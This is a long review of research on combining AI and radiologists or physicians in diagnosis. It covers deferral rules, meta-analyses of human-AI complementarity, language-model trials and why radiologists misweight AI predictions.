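The tuberculosis test is useful because deferral helped some systems but not others. It used chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, read by three radiologists and five commercial systems. The reference standard was a genetic test of sputum, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. Deferral raised the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points at about the same sensitivity, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. It did not significantly improve the two most accurate systems.

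Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral regions and trained it directly on the test cases. This isn't a fair test of performance, but it gives an upper limit for any rule based on the score alone. The improvement was still very small. A rejector that also used the X-ray might do better. A hospital could run this cheap check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

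### Adding the option of guidance

CoDoC and the system studied by Leibig and colleagues both deferred cases to clinicians who hadn't seen the model's answer. Sun and colleagues' 2026 study of chest X-rays added a third option: deferring the case and showing the radiologist the model's answer. Testing this option retrospectively requires recorded readings of the same images both with and without AI.

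Collab-CXR, a public dataset, has them. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, describe how 227 radiologists read subsets of 324 old chest X-rays from Stanford, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's history. The radiologists gave a probability for each of 104 possible findings. The AI, a model called CheXpert, covers 14 findings, so Sun and colleagues used only those. Their results were:

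| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists without AI | 91.9% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral, best version | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional guidance, best version | 97.5% |

The three-way version deferred 38% of cases and made about a third as many errors as the best baseline. If that result held in practice, it would be remarkable, because the three options it chooses between are almost equally accurate on average.

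### Can differences between findings explain the gain?

A rejector given only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, also scored 97.5%. It received neither the X-ray nor the AI's score, so it could only choose one reader for each of the 14 findings and use that reader for every patient. Adding image features lowered its accuracy to 94.4% or 96.1%, depending on how they were encoded.

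A "case" here is a single finding on a single X-ray. A fixed list that leaves 38% of cases to radiologists assigns them about 5 of the 14 findings on every X-ray. That might save some time per X-ray, but a radiologist would still have to open every image.

A fixed list can gain only from differences in accuracy between findings, and these would have to be large. The three options have error rates of 8.0%, 8.1% and 7.7%, which add up to 23.8%. If the chosen option is wrong 2.5% of the time, the other two must be wrong 10.7% of the time on average, about four times as often. Sun and colleagues do report that accuracy varies by finding, with the AI and the assisted radiologists furthest ahead of the unassisted ones on fluid around the lung, enlarged hearts and fractures.

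But if differences between findings are that large, ordinary deferral should have benefited too, because it can also use a list. The guidance option helps only where assisted radiologists are better than both the AI and unassisted radiologists, which seems to be rare. Sun and colleagues simulated assisted readers for two other datasets, and they say they matched the pattern in Collab-CXR. The assisted reader fell between the AI and the unassisted radiologist on all but 7 to 14% of findings, which is one or two findings in a list of 14. Two findings would have to improve by almost 40 points each to lift the overall accuracy from 92.0% to 97.5%. Nothing in the study suggests that showing radiologists the AI's answer has an effect near that size.

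More likely, the ordinary rejector failed to learn. Its 92.0% is exactly the AI's own accuracy, which is what a rejector scores if it never defers. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset. If so, the jump to 97.5% arose because one rejector trained successfully and the other didn't, and it is little evidence of the value of guidance. The dataset is public, so anyone could easily check this by calculating the accuracy of each option on each finding, then averaging the best of two and the best of three. Those averages are the most that a fixed list could achieve without and with guidance, respectively.

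### Other problems with the 97.5%

Sun and colleagues represented the human reader by pooling radiologists' readings of each X-ray into a single probability. They did this because different radiologists read different X-rays, which left too few readings per person to train on. Averaging several opinions usually cancels some individual mistakes. A hospital that defers a case normally gets one opinion, so human accuracy there would probably be lower than in the replay. Pooling also hides the differences between radiologists that might make deferral more useful.

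Sun and colleagues don't say which reference standard they used. Collab-CXR has two, one from a panel of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital and one from the average of the participants' own readings. The second would be a poor choice because it would score the pooled radiologists largely against themselves. The pooled radiologists would then have agreed with it nearly all the time, so the 91.9% suggests that Sun and colleagues used the panel.

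They also say that the AI was CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from written radiology reports. This is probably a slip, because the paper describes its AI outputs as probabilities, and the CheXbert column in Collab-CXR contains only zeros and ones. If the researchers did use that column, their "AI" was a summary of the original radiologist's report.

On the two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, three-way deferral reached 98.8% and 96.9%, while ordinary deferral reached 95.0% and 95.3%. These results don't settle the question because Sun and colleagues used real unassisted readings but simulated both the AI and the assisted radiologist. They did this by flipping correct answers at random, with a probability that depended on the finding.

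Assuming that errors are random makes deferral look much more effective than it is. In an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a finding, and an AI is wrong on a random 10% of the set. It misses 10 findings and flags 180 X-rays, half of them wrongly. If the 180 flagged X-rays go to a radiologist who is also wrong on a random 10%, the radiologist makes 18 errors. With the 10 missed findings, that makes 28 errors, so two readers who are each 90% accurate reach 97.2% together. In practice, AIs and radiologists tend to struggle with the same images, so the radiologist would repeat many of the AI's mistakes and the gain would be smaller.

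*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is a better analysis of the Collab-CXR readings. It tests rules that choose between the same three options according to the AI's score for one finding, and it focuses on airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung). The study used the Mount Sinai panel as the standard and counted a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding. With errors weighted this way, the most accurate rule had a lower total error than radiologists reading alone. It also saved about $4.90 of the $10 that a reading cost.

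However, the rule rarely chose guidance. Even when the researchers set an extremely high penalty for a missed finding, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they read without the AI. So these recorded readings support deferral, but mainly the ordinary kind, in which the radiologist reads alone. A later section explains why the assisted readings were disappointing.

### Was it the first study with real readings?

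Sun and colleagues claim too much when they describe their work as the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. Leibig and colleagues replayed real screening decisions in 2022, and CoDoC learned its deferral rule from such decisions soon afterwards. Mozannar and colleagues used individual radiologists' readings of chest X-rays in 2023. The idea of choosing when to show the AI's answer isn't entirely new either, since Agarwal and colleagues already looked for the best way to combine AI and radiologists in a version of their radiology paper posted in June 2023.

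Sun and colleagues may still be the first to test the formal two-stage losses from the theory on real readings of medical images.

### Can a chatbot's stated confidence decide what to defer?

CoDoC relies on a diagnostic model's numerical score. Vision-language models, which generate text answers to questions about an image, don't always give the user such a score, but users can prompt them for a confidence rating. A simple deferral rule would accept the answers with high ratings and send the rest to a radiologist.

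Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested this on eight publicly downloadable models. They showed each model single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether there was a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers. They then tried every possible confidence threshold and looked for the largest set of answers with an acceptable error rate.

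For the glioma patients, no threshold kept any model's error rate to 5% or less on the slices it answered, even though the researchers picked the thresholds after seeing the correct answers, which a hospital can't do. With up to 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

Stated confidence depended mostly on which answer a model gave and hardly on whether the answer was right. Across both groups, Gemma-4-12B stated an average confidence of 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumour and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. Its average for "no tumour" was 90.5% whether that answer was right or wrong. At a 20% error limit, accepting all of its "tumour" answers kept 52% of the glioma slices, compared with 48% for the best confidence threshold. Recalibrating the stated numbers wouldn't help, because it leaves the order of the cases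 unchanged.

Confidence was also a poor indicator of which cases were difficult. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate was nearly twice as high for the largest lesions as for the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

Testing on the wrong patients can hide all this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would meet a 20% error limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring any slices, but on the glioma patients it found the abnormality in only 4% of the slices that had one. Testing on the healthy volunteers couldn't reveal these misses, because the only possible error on their slices was a false alarm.

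The study's limits may partly explain the models' poor results. The models were shown one slice, while a radiologist would see the whole scan. The correct answers came from outlines drawn with the help of several types of MRI image, so some lesions may not have been visible on that slice. The largest model has 27 billion parameters and is well behind the best systems of late 2026. The study included no clinicians' readings, so it tests whether stated confidence is a usable signal, not whether deferral would improve diagnosis. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point to other work in which probabilities taken from inside a model did better than the confidence it states. Those probabilities would be the obvious signal to try next, on patients seen in ordinary hospital practice.

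### How people read a deferred case

Even a perfect replay of recorded readings can't show how radiologists would behave once deferral is in use. The radiologists in the German and British archives were reading ordinary screening exams, most of them clearly normal. Under deferral, they would no longer read the easy exams, whether clearly normal or clearly suspicious. Leibig and colleagues note that the deferred exams contained about the same proportion of cancers as screening as a whole, so readers might not need to expect more cancer. But they would know that nearly every exam they read was one the model couldn't settle.

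What radiologists are told may matter too. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, point out that most theories of deferral treat the human's answer as fixed, although experiments show that it changes with how the AI's output is presented. In their framework, a system learns from past cases both which cases to defer and what to show the human, but it can only learn about forms of presentation that those cases include. Old mammography records include no readings by someone who knew that a model had deferred the exam. Collab-CXR has readings made with the AI's prediction on screen, but that AI never deferred any cases.

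The effect of knowing that the model was unsure wouldn't have to be enormous to matter. In the British replay with a single reader, CoDoC deferred about 15% of exams and raised specificity by 2.6 points over the model alone. The readers must have correctly cleared about 17 more of every 100 deferred healthy women than the model would have. If that knowledge made readers recall 17 more of every 100 of these women, the gain in specificity would disappear.

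## Do clinicians diagnose more accurately when they see a model's answer?

Clinicians usually diagnose more accurately when they can see a model's answer. But when the model is more accurate than the unassisted clinicians, the assisted clinicians usually do worse than the model alone. Complementarity means that assisted clinicians outperform both unassisted clinicians and the model alone, and many studies that report a benefit show only that they outperform unassisted clinicians.

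Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that in many studies, people did better with AI help because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by copying its every answer. If assisted clinicians still do worse than the model alone, a hospital might accept the lower accuracy for legal or ethical reasons, but it can't claim that the clinician makes the diagnosis more accurate.

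### What the meta-analyses found

The main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine, that had measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

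The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination beat the human by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54, so, very roughly, assistance closed a little over half of the gap between them.

In more than 95% of these systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. That person can be more accurate than the AI only by correcting more errors than they introduce. The better the AI is relative to the person, the more often it is right when they disagree, so the person has to choose more carefully when to override it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at making that choice. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. For fake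 hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with its help.

The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the two figures come largely from different experiments. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and some extraction errors probably remain.

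Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is encouraging for deferral, but the evidence is only a correlation, and deferral divides up patients rather than parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed the division of work in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

Meta-analyses limited to medicine are less informative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models, but only two had comparable scores for diagnosis or treatment decisions. When those two were pooled, clinicians scored 4.9 percentage points higher with a model than alone, but the plausible range for a new setting ran from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in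 Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found a benefit, but that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

Participants in these experiments may also have had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included experimental conditions in which participants received the correct answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations scored 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied the feedback itself. If feedback matters, it will be hard to provide in radiology because the wait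 for a correct diagnosis is long.

### Seven clinical studies side by side

Campagner and colleagues compiled seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last row is the bowel lesion study from the first section.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% |
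| Bleeding on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Only the last three studies found complementarity. The clinicians were better than the AI in those three and worse in the first four, which matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is the least certain because the study used only 12 images. Only the last two studies used a real AI tool. The others simulated one, so their results may not apply to the errors that real software makes.

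Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their own counts suggest a different explanation, because clinicians lost far more accuracy by ignoring the AI's good advice than by accepting its bad advice. In these studies, clinicians who were right at first kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when the AI contradicted them. When the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the clinician ended up with the correct answer only 16% to 41% of the time.

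### Aneurysms, fractures and drafted reports

Some reports that AI helps radiologists are based on studies in which no radiologist saw the AI's answer. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a test of an Aidoc product on 3,856 scans of blood vessels in the head. The software found 84.6% of the aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), and the radiologists found 71.8%. The software caught 55 cases that the radiologists hadn't reported, which the article describes as a 39% increase in detection. But the radiologists read every scan without the software's results, so they would gain the full 39% only if they accepted every correct alert.

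The published percentages imply the following approximate counts:

| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real aneurysm cases found | 141 | 166 |
| Found by this reader only | 30 | 55 |
| False alarms | 11 | 46 |

A radiologist checking the scans that only the AI had flagged would find 55 real cases mixed with up to 46 false alarms. The benefit depends on how well the radiologist can tell them apart, which the study didn't test. The study's total of 196 cases equals the number found by at least one of the two readers, so it apparently left out aneurysms that both missed. Both reported sensitivities are therefore probably too high.

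The CT fracture studies pooled by Husarek and colleagues included assisted readings. AI alone was slightly more accurate than unassisted readers, and showing readers its output brought minimal further improvement, though these estimates come mostly from different sets of scans.

When a model drafts the report, the radiologist edits a full text instead of considering a score or a mark on the image. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, summarise a study in which drafts of chest X-ray reports made radiologists faster and more sensitive to some findings, without lowering the overall quality of their reports. In a study of Google's Flamingo-CXR model, experts often rated the AI's reports as equal to or better than human ones, and rated AI drafts edited by a clinician even higher.

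These results are promising, but a preference for a report is weak evidence that its diagnosis is right. A well-written report that leaves out a small tumour can still look better than a clumsy one that mentions it. Developers such as Google and Aidoc also have an interest in the outcome. A more useful study would have independent researchers count the errors in drafts, edited drafts and unassisted reports on the same patients, using biopsy or follow-up as the reference standard where possible.

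### Which radiologists benefit?

If AI helps some radiologists and harms others, a hospital might want to show it only to those it helps. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict who would benefit. They used the Collab-CXR chest X-ray readings of 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks. They measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the probability a radiologist gave for a finding and the reference probability.

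Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. With AI, the change ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. On whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Part of this spread is luck, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases. After correcting for this statistically, the half who benefited most still improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36, so the average benefit was close to zero.

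Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not individually predict which radiologists would benefit from seeing a model's answer. When Yu and colleagues combined the three into one prediction, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

Radiologists' skill without AI didn't reliably predict how much they benefited from it. A radiologist who happens to have a bad run without AI will probably do better on the next reading, even if the AI doesn't help. This regression to the mean makes weak readers appear to benefit most. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unassisted error went with an apparent gain of 0.36 points. When they used separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant. Claims that AI mainly helps weaker readers should be checked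 for regression to the mean.

This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis's finding that assistance helps more when the AI outperforms the human, because the meta-analysis compares whole experiments, while Yu and colleagues compare individuals within a single experiment.

The AI's accuracy affected how much radiologists benefited more than any characteristic of the radiologists did. They benefited more when its prediction was close to the truth, and inaccurate predictions reduced their accuracy. A hospital would probably gain more by choosing which cases to show with AI predictions than by choosing which radiologists see them. Deferral with optional guidance is based on this idea, but the rejector would have to detect the AI's errors in advance.

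### Physicians using language models

Ethan Goh of Stanford (not the Goh of the Singapore mammography study) and colleagues published the best-known early trial in 2024. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. All of them had the usual reference tools, and half also had GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored their reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they tested none of these explanations.

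A second trial gave 92 physicians five cases about treatment and other next steps. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better interface would help. It used the same type of case and scoring as the 2024 trial, but with GPT-4 customised to list where its assessment and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and to comment on both. A facilitator also showed all 70 participants how to paste in the whole case. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians with conventional tools only.

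The interface may well explain why these physicians gained more than those in the 2024 trial, but the study can't prove it because no group used ordinary GPT-4. The 75% is the score for the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI, not the score of a separate control group. Across 30 responses, the AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. Both figures are higher than the scores of the two assisted groups, but the differences aren't statistically significant.

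The transcripts also revealed a flaw in the design. The researchers had told the AI to assess each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but when the AI already had that answer, it seems to have influenced the AI's assessment. That influence would make the AI less likely to catch the physician's mistakes.

Physicians using newer models can still do worse than AI alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 generalist physicians real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The questions concerned what to do next, so the study tested management more than diagnosis. Physicians did better with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left out good recommendations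 it had made. Adding those recommendations to the physicians' answers would have made them better than both the original answers and the AI's.

Another option is to combine physicians' and AI answers statistically, without asking a physician to judge the AI's advice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 human and AI diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed humans and AI were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because the two tended to make different errors. This suggests that physicians have useful information to add, and that much of it goes unused when they work with an AI in the usual way.

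Training might help too, but the evidence is thin. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, doctors scored higher on simulated cases when they used AI after a course on it than they had before. The doctors were volunteers. The study compared their scores only with their own earlier ones, so it can't separate the effect of the course from that of the AI.

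### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that test sets usually contain far more disease than ordinary practice. Suppose showing radiologists an AI's answer raises their sensitivity from 80% to 88% and lowers their specificity from 90% to 87%. In a test set where half of the patients are ill, their accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%. In a screening population where 1% are ill, the same changes lower accuracy from 89.9% to 87%. Test sets can also be too easy. In the fracture studies, AI sensitivity was 89% when researchers excluded some types of patient and 85% when they didn't.

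The order of reading also matters. In many studies, clinicians answer, see the AI's output and answer again. This design shows who changed their mind, but it also gives clinicians a second look at the case, which might improve some answers without any AI. A control group that looked twice without AI would separate the two effects. Answering first could also make clinicians reluctant to change their minds. When Everett and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the AI first, overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

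A trial can also show a larger benefit when its readers are less expert. As the Singapore mammography study showed, junior residents make more mistakes than consultants, so the AI has more to correct. Similarly, the generalists in the trial by Wu and colleagues were answering questions meant for specialists, who would probably have gained less.

Finally, a study that doesn't report the model's own accuracy can make assistance look better than it is. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 written questions each, before and after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that CORA's answers were right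 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by copying them.

The physicians also judged whether the sources CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. They were also easier to mislead when they thought a source supported CORA's answer. They kept their own correct answer against a wrong one from CORA in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference.

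These judgments allow a rough test of deferral. Suppose a system had handed a question back to the physician whenever that physician thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer. The published counts imply these accuracies:

| | Some support (568 answers) | No support (168 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 75% | 58% |
| Physicians with CORA | 88% | 65% |
| CORA alone | 92% | 73% |

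Lack of support was a good sign that CORA might be wrong. But physicians also found those questions harder, and deferring them to an unassisted physician would have lowered accuracy on them from 73% to 58%. Showing the physician CORA's answer would have recovered only about half of that loss. These were written questions with fixed answer options, so physicians might do better with a real patient they could examine and question.

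## Why can a more accurate model fail to help the radiologist who sees it?

A more accurate model helps a radiologist only if the radiologist combines its answer correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues showed 227 radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and the radiologists' average accuracy didn't improve. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated each prediction as new evidence, although much of it came from the X-ray they had just looked at.

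### The 227-radiologist experiment

This experiment produced the Collab-CXR readings. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions, with and without the AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the effect of the history shows whether radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

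Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have taken far more of them. Each one therefore worked under all four conditions, in one of three versions of the experiment:

| Radiologists | What each one did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition | Never shows the same radiologist reading the same patient with and without AI |
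| 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second look might change the answer even without AI |

The reference standard counted a finding as present if the five experts on the Mount Sinai panel gave it an average probability above 50%. The panel had also seen the clinical history, which probably makes the history look somewhat more useful than it is. The main results held under several other standards, including one limited to cases where the panel was clear.

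### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's gave an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's. But the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the expert standard did not fall significantly, and the radiologists took about 4% longer per patient. The clinical history, in contrast, reduced that distance by 4%.

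Seeing the AI's predictions barely changed radiologists' average accuracy because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, and less accurate when the probability was near the middle of the scale.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. An estimate of 2%, for example, can hardly go lower on the next reading. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because that prediction doesn't change between readings.

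A person who uses extra information perfectly shouldn't become less accurate on average, since they could always ignore it. The radiologists did become less accurate when the model's predictions were uncertain, so they were making some kind of mistake.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists changed their minds. Their model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The advantage of this scale is that separate pieces of evidence simply add up:

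log-odds after advice = b × AI evidence + d × own log-odds

Someone who perfectly combined the AI's evidence with their own estimate would give each its full weight, so b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on their own estimate) would both equal 1. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, and automation bias means that b is larger. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own estimate most of its weight.

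For someone who hasn't seen the X-ray, the "AI evidence" is the AI's log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate, which is how common the finding is. For a radiologist who has seen the X-ray, it is only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Using the first, larger quantity for the radiologist is called signal dependence neglect, because it treats two signals from the same image as if they were independent.

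Suppose that a finding is present in 20% of patients. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates 10%, and the AI gives 45%:

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | −1.39 |
| Radiologist alone | 10% | −2.20 |
| AI | 45% | −0.20 |

The naive AI evidence is −0.20 − (−1.39) = 1.19. Ignoring random noise, the radiologist's new log-odds are 0.26 × 1.19 + 0.88 × (−2.20), or about −1.63, a probability of about 16%. Part of this rise would happen without the AI evidence, because d is below 1 and so every estimate moves slightly towards 50%. This alone would take the radiologist from 10% to about 12.6%.

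Whether the rest of the rise is justified depends on what the AI detected. If its 45% reflects a faint shadow that the radiologist had already recognised as a fold of skin, the AI adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 10%, because raising it would count the shadow twice.

Double counting can even push an estimate the wrong way. If the radiologist had started at 60%, the same formula would raise the estimate to about 66%, although the AI's 45% is lower. That 45% is more likely a reason for doubt, because it was based on the same suspicious X-ray and was still only 45%. The formula raises the estimate because 45% is above the 20% base rate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the real radiologists' estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them.

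Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the naive evidence with an estimate of the correct evidence for each reading. The last column shows how seeing the AI changed the average distance from the expert standard, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Naive evidence compared with correct evidence | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
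| Same direction, too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by how common they are, these effects average +0.2 points, which is close to zero and fits the overall result. The test isn't perfect, because the correct evidence is an estimate. It assumes that the probabilities a radiologist gave without AI capture everything that the radiologist and the AI both saw in the image. Still, models without double counting fitted the data much worse and could not reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions.

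### Why neglect alone could not make the advice harmful

A radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction and stops too early. Suppose the radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the probability is above 33%, and starts at 25%. To isolate neglect, set b to 0.26 and d to 1, and assume no double counting:

| Probability the AI's new information justifies | Radiologist's new estimate | Decision |
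|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29% | No follow-up, the same as without AI |
| 70% | 36% | Follow-up, as it should be |

In the 40% case the AI's information is wasted, but the decision is no worse than it would have been without the AI. The radiologist crosses the threshold only when someone who used the information fully would also cross it. If neglect is the only error, any change of decision is therefore an improvement on average.

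Double counting removes this protection, because the radiologist may move too far or in the wrong direction. Neglect then limits the error. In the earlier example, a radiologist who double counted but gave everything its full weight would have gone from 10% to 27% instead of 16%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates worse unless they also learn to allow for the overlap. It might help them to ask whether the AI's probability is higher or lower than they would expect from what they already see on the X-ray.

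### AI alone or radiologist alone

These mistakes explain why the best rule for dividing the airspace opacity cases rarely showed radiologists the AI's prediction. If a missed finding cost less than about $100, the AI decided almost every case alone. Even when misses were extremely costly, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases in the replay of these readings.

Assisted reading offered little benefit both when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and when it was uncertain. In the first case, the AI's prediction improved the radiologists' answers but didn't save them time, and the AI alone did better still. In the second, radiologists working alone did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them worse.

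This division suits the way these radiologists used the AI. If they had combined its predictions with their own information perfectly, the best policy would have shown them the prediction in every case they read. Assuming each miss costs $10,000, the AI would still have decided 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist who combined the information perfectly would have made the same decisions in those cases. The case against assisted reading would therefore be weaker if training could correct the mistakes radiologists make in combining the information.

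### How far the results apply

The experiment used an AI from 2019 that is well behind the best current systems. A better AI would not necessarily make assistance more useful, because a hospital could also get more accurate readings from the AI alone.

The analysis also covers one finding at a time, so it overstates the time saved if a radiologist still has to open the X-ray to check for other findings.

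The most important limitation may be that the radiologists had little time to become familiar with the AI. They received written instructions, a video and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used other AI tools before. This introduction was reasonable, but it isn't equivalent to years of working with the same software.

Radiologists change how they respond to a model as they use it longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large academic health system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year and 12% by the second.

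The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they did not have an independent diagnosis for every scan. The developer also improved the software's interface during the study. Even after five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

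### Which radiologists gain

In the 227-radiologist experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings. Yu and colleagues found that a radiologist's accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) suggests that accuracy matters more when one also considers how well radiologists judge their own accuracy.

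Suppose two radiologists are both right 85% of the time, but one is 86% confident on average and the other is 97% confident. On Martin's measure, the first is better calibrated and would be expected to gain more from the AI.

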